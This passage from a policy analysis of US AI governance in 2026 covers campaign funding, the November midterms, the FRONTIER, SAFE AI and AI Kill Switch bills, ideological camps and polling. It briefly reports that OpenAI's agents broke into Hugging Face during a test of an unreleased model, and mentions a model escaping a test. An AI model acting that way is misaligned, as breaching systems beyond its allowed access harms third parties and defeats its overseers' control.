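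AI companies and their owners were meanwhile funding the campaign. Leading the Future, a political committee whose main backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wanted a single, light set of national rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's total was about six times Anthropic's donation, though these were the sums available early in the year, not final spending.

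Both groups planned to support candidates from both parties. A company that expects power to change hands has good reason to support both, so the money is a poor guide to which party is friendlier to the industry. Brockman also gave $25 million of his own money to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

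On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. That result combines two issues, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about frontier models. Voters were also thinking about the cost of living and Trump.

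When the new Congress begins in January 2027, Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass most bills. Overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all agreed. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, so a federal AI law will probably need either his consent or many Republicans to vote against him.

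### The proposals of 19 November

Two weeks after the election, members of Congress published plans for two federal laws on frontier AI. One was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The other, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, came from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. Both plans would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, but not more lenient ones.

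Incident reporting shows the difference between a federal floor and a complete override. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. If a federal law set a seven-day deadline and overrode both states, companies would have seven days everywhere. If the law were a floor, companies in California would have to report within seven days, but New York could keep its 72 hours. The floor would protect more people, but a company operating nationally would still have to follow two deadlines.

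The table compares the two plans with Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced in July with Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. Details of the act come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main powers | In the July version, a Commerce Department official sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |
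| Who checks the company | Licensed private organisations, assigned by the government | Outside evaluators and federal oversight | Homeland Security |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the June draft | Civil penalties, with no amounts in the sponsors' announcement | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Stricter state laws | Survive | Survive | Not the bill's subject |
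| Republican support | Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November | Maloy | Moran |

Trahan's revision would also expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose and audit any use of AI to build its own successors. It would displace only weaker state laws, which meets the main Democratic objection to the June draft but removes something Obernolte wanted. His office had promoted the July bill as a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). Companies also have less reason to support a federal law if they must still follow the strictest state's law.

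Maloy, a Republican, wants the floor. She said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs that developers of the most powerful systems should have to show "they've done their homework", and that the bill left room for Utah's own safeguards. Her argument relies on the traditional conservative preference for state government, which the 2025 freeze had set aside. Jacobs gave a more typically Democratic reason, that no industry should police itself. Neither plan had a full text by late November, so nobody can yet say how an emergency order would work or whether a company could appeal it.

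Lieu's bill has gaps. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, it would leave out a new model in its first year on sale. It also covers only incidents that happen outside structured tests and involve systems the company offers to others. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face two days before Lieu introduced the bill, but that attack began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

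A large company might be able to pay the $20 million fine for defying an emergency order, though it would also have to defy the government in public for as long as it kept paying. OpenAI's revenue in August was running at more than $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, so the fine would be less than a fifth of its daily revenue.

### What each camp wants

Progressives object to the power of AI companies as well as to the risk of accidents. Sanders argues that the public should own part of AI because companies trained it on what the public wrote, drew and posted. In June he proposed that the government take a 50% stake in the largest AI firms, with half the seats on their boards. The government could use its votes to block harmful decisions and might pay the public a dividend, as Alaska does from its oil. Later he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

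Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, would instead require every AI company to have a public charter and renew it every ten years. Under her framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. Unions and the public would get seats on their boards, and no company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

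These plans address a problem that safety tests cannot, since a safe model can still make its owners immensely powerful. But they also create conflicts of interest. If Sanders's fund owned half of a company that stood to gain $2 billion from a risky release, the government would gain $1 billion from a release it was supposed to judge. But unlike an ordinary shareholder, the government would have to answer to the people at risk, which gives it some reason to be careful. Jayapal's plan would let a majority in Congress refuse a charter to a company it disliked, which should concern anyone who thought the government had treated Anthropic unfairly.

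Pro-growth Democrats want federal rules for the largest developers, but fear that too many rules will hold the industry back. This group includes Trahan, and included Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047. Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, and he wanted Congress to pass Obernolte's legislation. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a centre-left technology lobby, complained of a "creep of blue state laws" and wanted federal standards and public investment to compete with China. The weakness of this position is that its supporters offer the industry uniform rules before Congress has shown it can write good ones. If Congress overrides the states and the federal regulator then does little, people will have less protection than before.

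Libertarians value the freedom to build and publish, and distrust any agency with power over AI. Adam Thierer had called for a freeze on new AI rules as a "learning period", so that companies could innovate while the government watched for real harm. He and others also argue that a large state should not set rules for the whole country merely because every company sells there. But a federal override would concentrate the power of fifty state governments in one. In June, a single department switched off a model with a letter, which is a good example of what a libertarian might fear from such concentration. The libertarian case against new AI laws therefore also supports limiting the government's existing powers, which few politicians on the right have asked for.

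The technology industry's right wing shares the libertarians' dislike of regulation but wants the state to be active in other ways. Its members argue that AI will bring growth and cures, that China will win if the United States slows down, and that established companies use safety rules to keep out startups. JD Vance made this last argument when he was a senator. As Franzen describes, the Trump administration supported open models and faster permits for data centres, and promoted American AI abroad. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, said companies could not "really survive" under 50 different frameworks.

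Some of these arguments have weak points. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions, so the patchwork is smaller than the number of states suggests. The industry has also helped write the alternative. Franzen, citing Semafor, reports that Mark Zuckerberg circulated language that became the voluntary White House Accord. Competition with China is a better argument, because a delay that affects only American companies could help Chinese ones, but it applies much less to a duty to report accidents.

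The populist right starts from concern for families, workers and local government. Its members think technology companies harmed children with social media and will harm them again with chatbots, and they see no reason to trust executives who finance both parties. Hawley's GUARD Act would restrict AI companions for children and make it a crime to produce a sexually explicit chatbot. Cochrane fears that a broad federal ban on state laws would leave nothing in their place. Some in this camp also distrust AI for much the same reason as Sanders, which is that it may give a few people control over everyone else's livelihood.

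Trump does not fit into any one of these camps. In June, days before his government shut down Anthropic's models, he said AI companies might give the American public partial ownership, an idea close to Sanders's. By late September he was vowing never to "stifle" the industry.

### Whether the left wants regulation and the right does not

The table sets the simple claim against some of the decisions above.

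| Decision | What each party did | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| House budget vote, May 2025 | Only Republicans voted for a bill that froze state AI laws | Partly, since the bill was mainly about other things |
| RAISE Act in the New York Senate, June 2025 | At least 17 of 22 Republicans voted for it | No |
| Senate vote on the freeze, July 2025 | All Democrats and all but one Republican voted to remove it | No |
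| Order withdrawing Fable 5, June 2026 | A Republican administration restricted a model | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Three sponsors from each party | No |
| House leaders, September 2026 | Jeffries wanted Congress to act, and Johnson wanted companies to regulate themselves | Yes |

The claim that left and right divide on AI governance is most accurate for party leaders and for which states have passed frontier laws. AP reports that Republicans in Congress had focused mostly on supporting innovation during their two years in the majority, while Democrats intended to set safeguards. Sanders and Jayapal, both on the left, have proposed the most far-reaching plans. No Republican leader has proposed anything similar, though Trump briefly showed interest in public shares.

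Voters divide much less clearly between left and right. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, while 9% chose faster development. Hendrix reports that the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

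The gap between the parties was 9 percentage points in the Gallup poll and 24 in the Annenberg poll. Wording may explain part of the difference, because Gallup asked people what they valued, while Annenberg asked them to criticise a government that Republicans had just elected. Neither question mentioned a particular law or its cost, and most people have little reason to know what a safety framework is. The polls are good evidence that Republican voters do not share Johnson's confidence in self-regulation, but not that they would support any given bill. In September 2026, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

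The claim is also too broad, because people want different kinds of regulation for different reasons. Hawley and Jacobs both want to restrain AI companies, but a Hawley supporter may care most about a child talking to a chatbot and a Jacobs supporter about a model that escapes from a test. Scalise wants states to regulate less, but he would use a federal law to forbid them to act. The three questions from the first chapter, about markets, officials and concentrated corporate power, explain these alliances better than left and right do. Bannon and Sanders agree about concentrated corporate power, and Roy opposes Scalise because they disagree about which government to trust.

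Such alliances can block a bill more easily than they can pass one. Ninety-nine senators could vote against the freeze without agreeing on what the states should then do. Supporters of a federal law must agree on who inspects the companies, what happens to state rules and when officials may stop a model. Obernolte and Trahan came close to such an agreement in July, but Trahan may have lost Obernolte's support because of the first change her own party demanded.

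European parties divide differently. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the main groups of the centre-left, centre and centre-right all supported it. A social democrat and a liberal had led Parliament's negotiations. The sharpest dispute over the largest models set governments against Parliament. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. A centrist president led France, a social democrat led Germany's coalition and Giorgia Meloni, from the hard right, led Italy. France and Germany both had young AI companies that they hoped would compete with American ones, and this probably mattered more than ideology. European parties divide along more familiar lines over policing, where the left has pressed for tighter limits on facial recognition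 and the centre-right has defended more exceptions.
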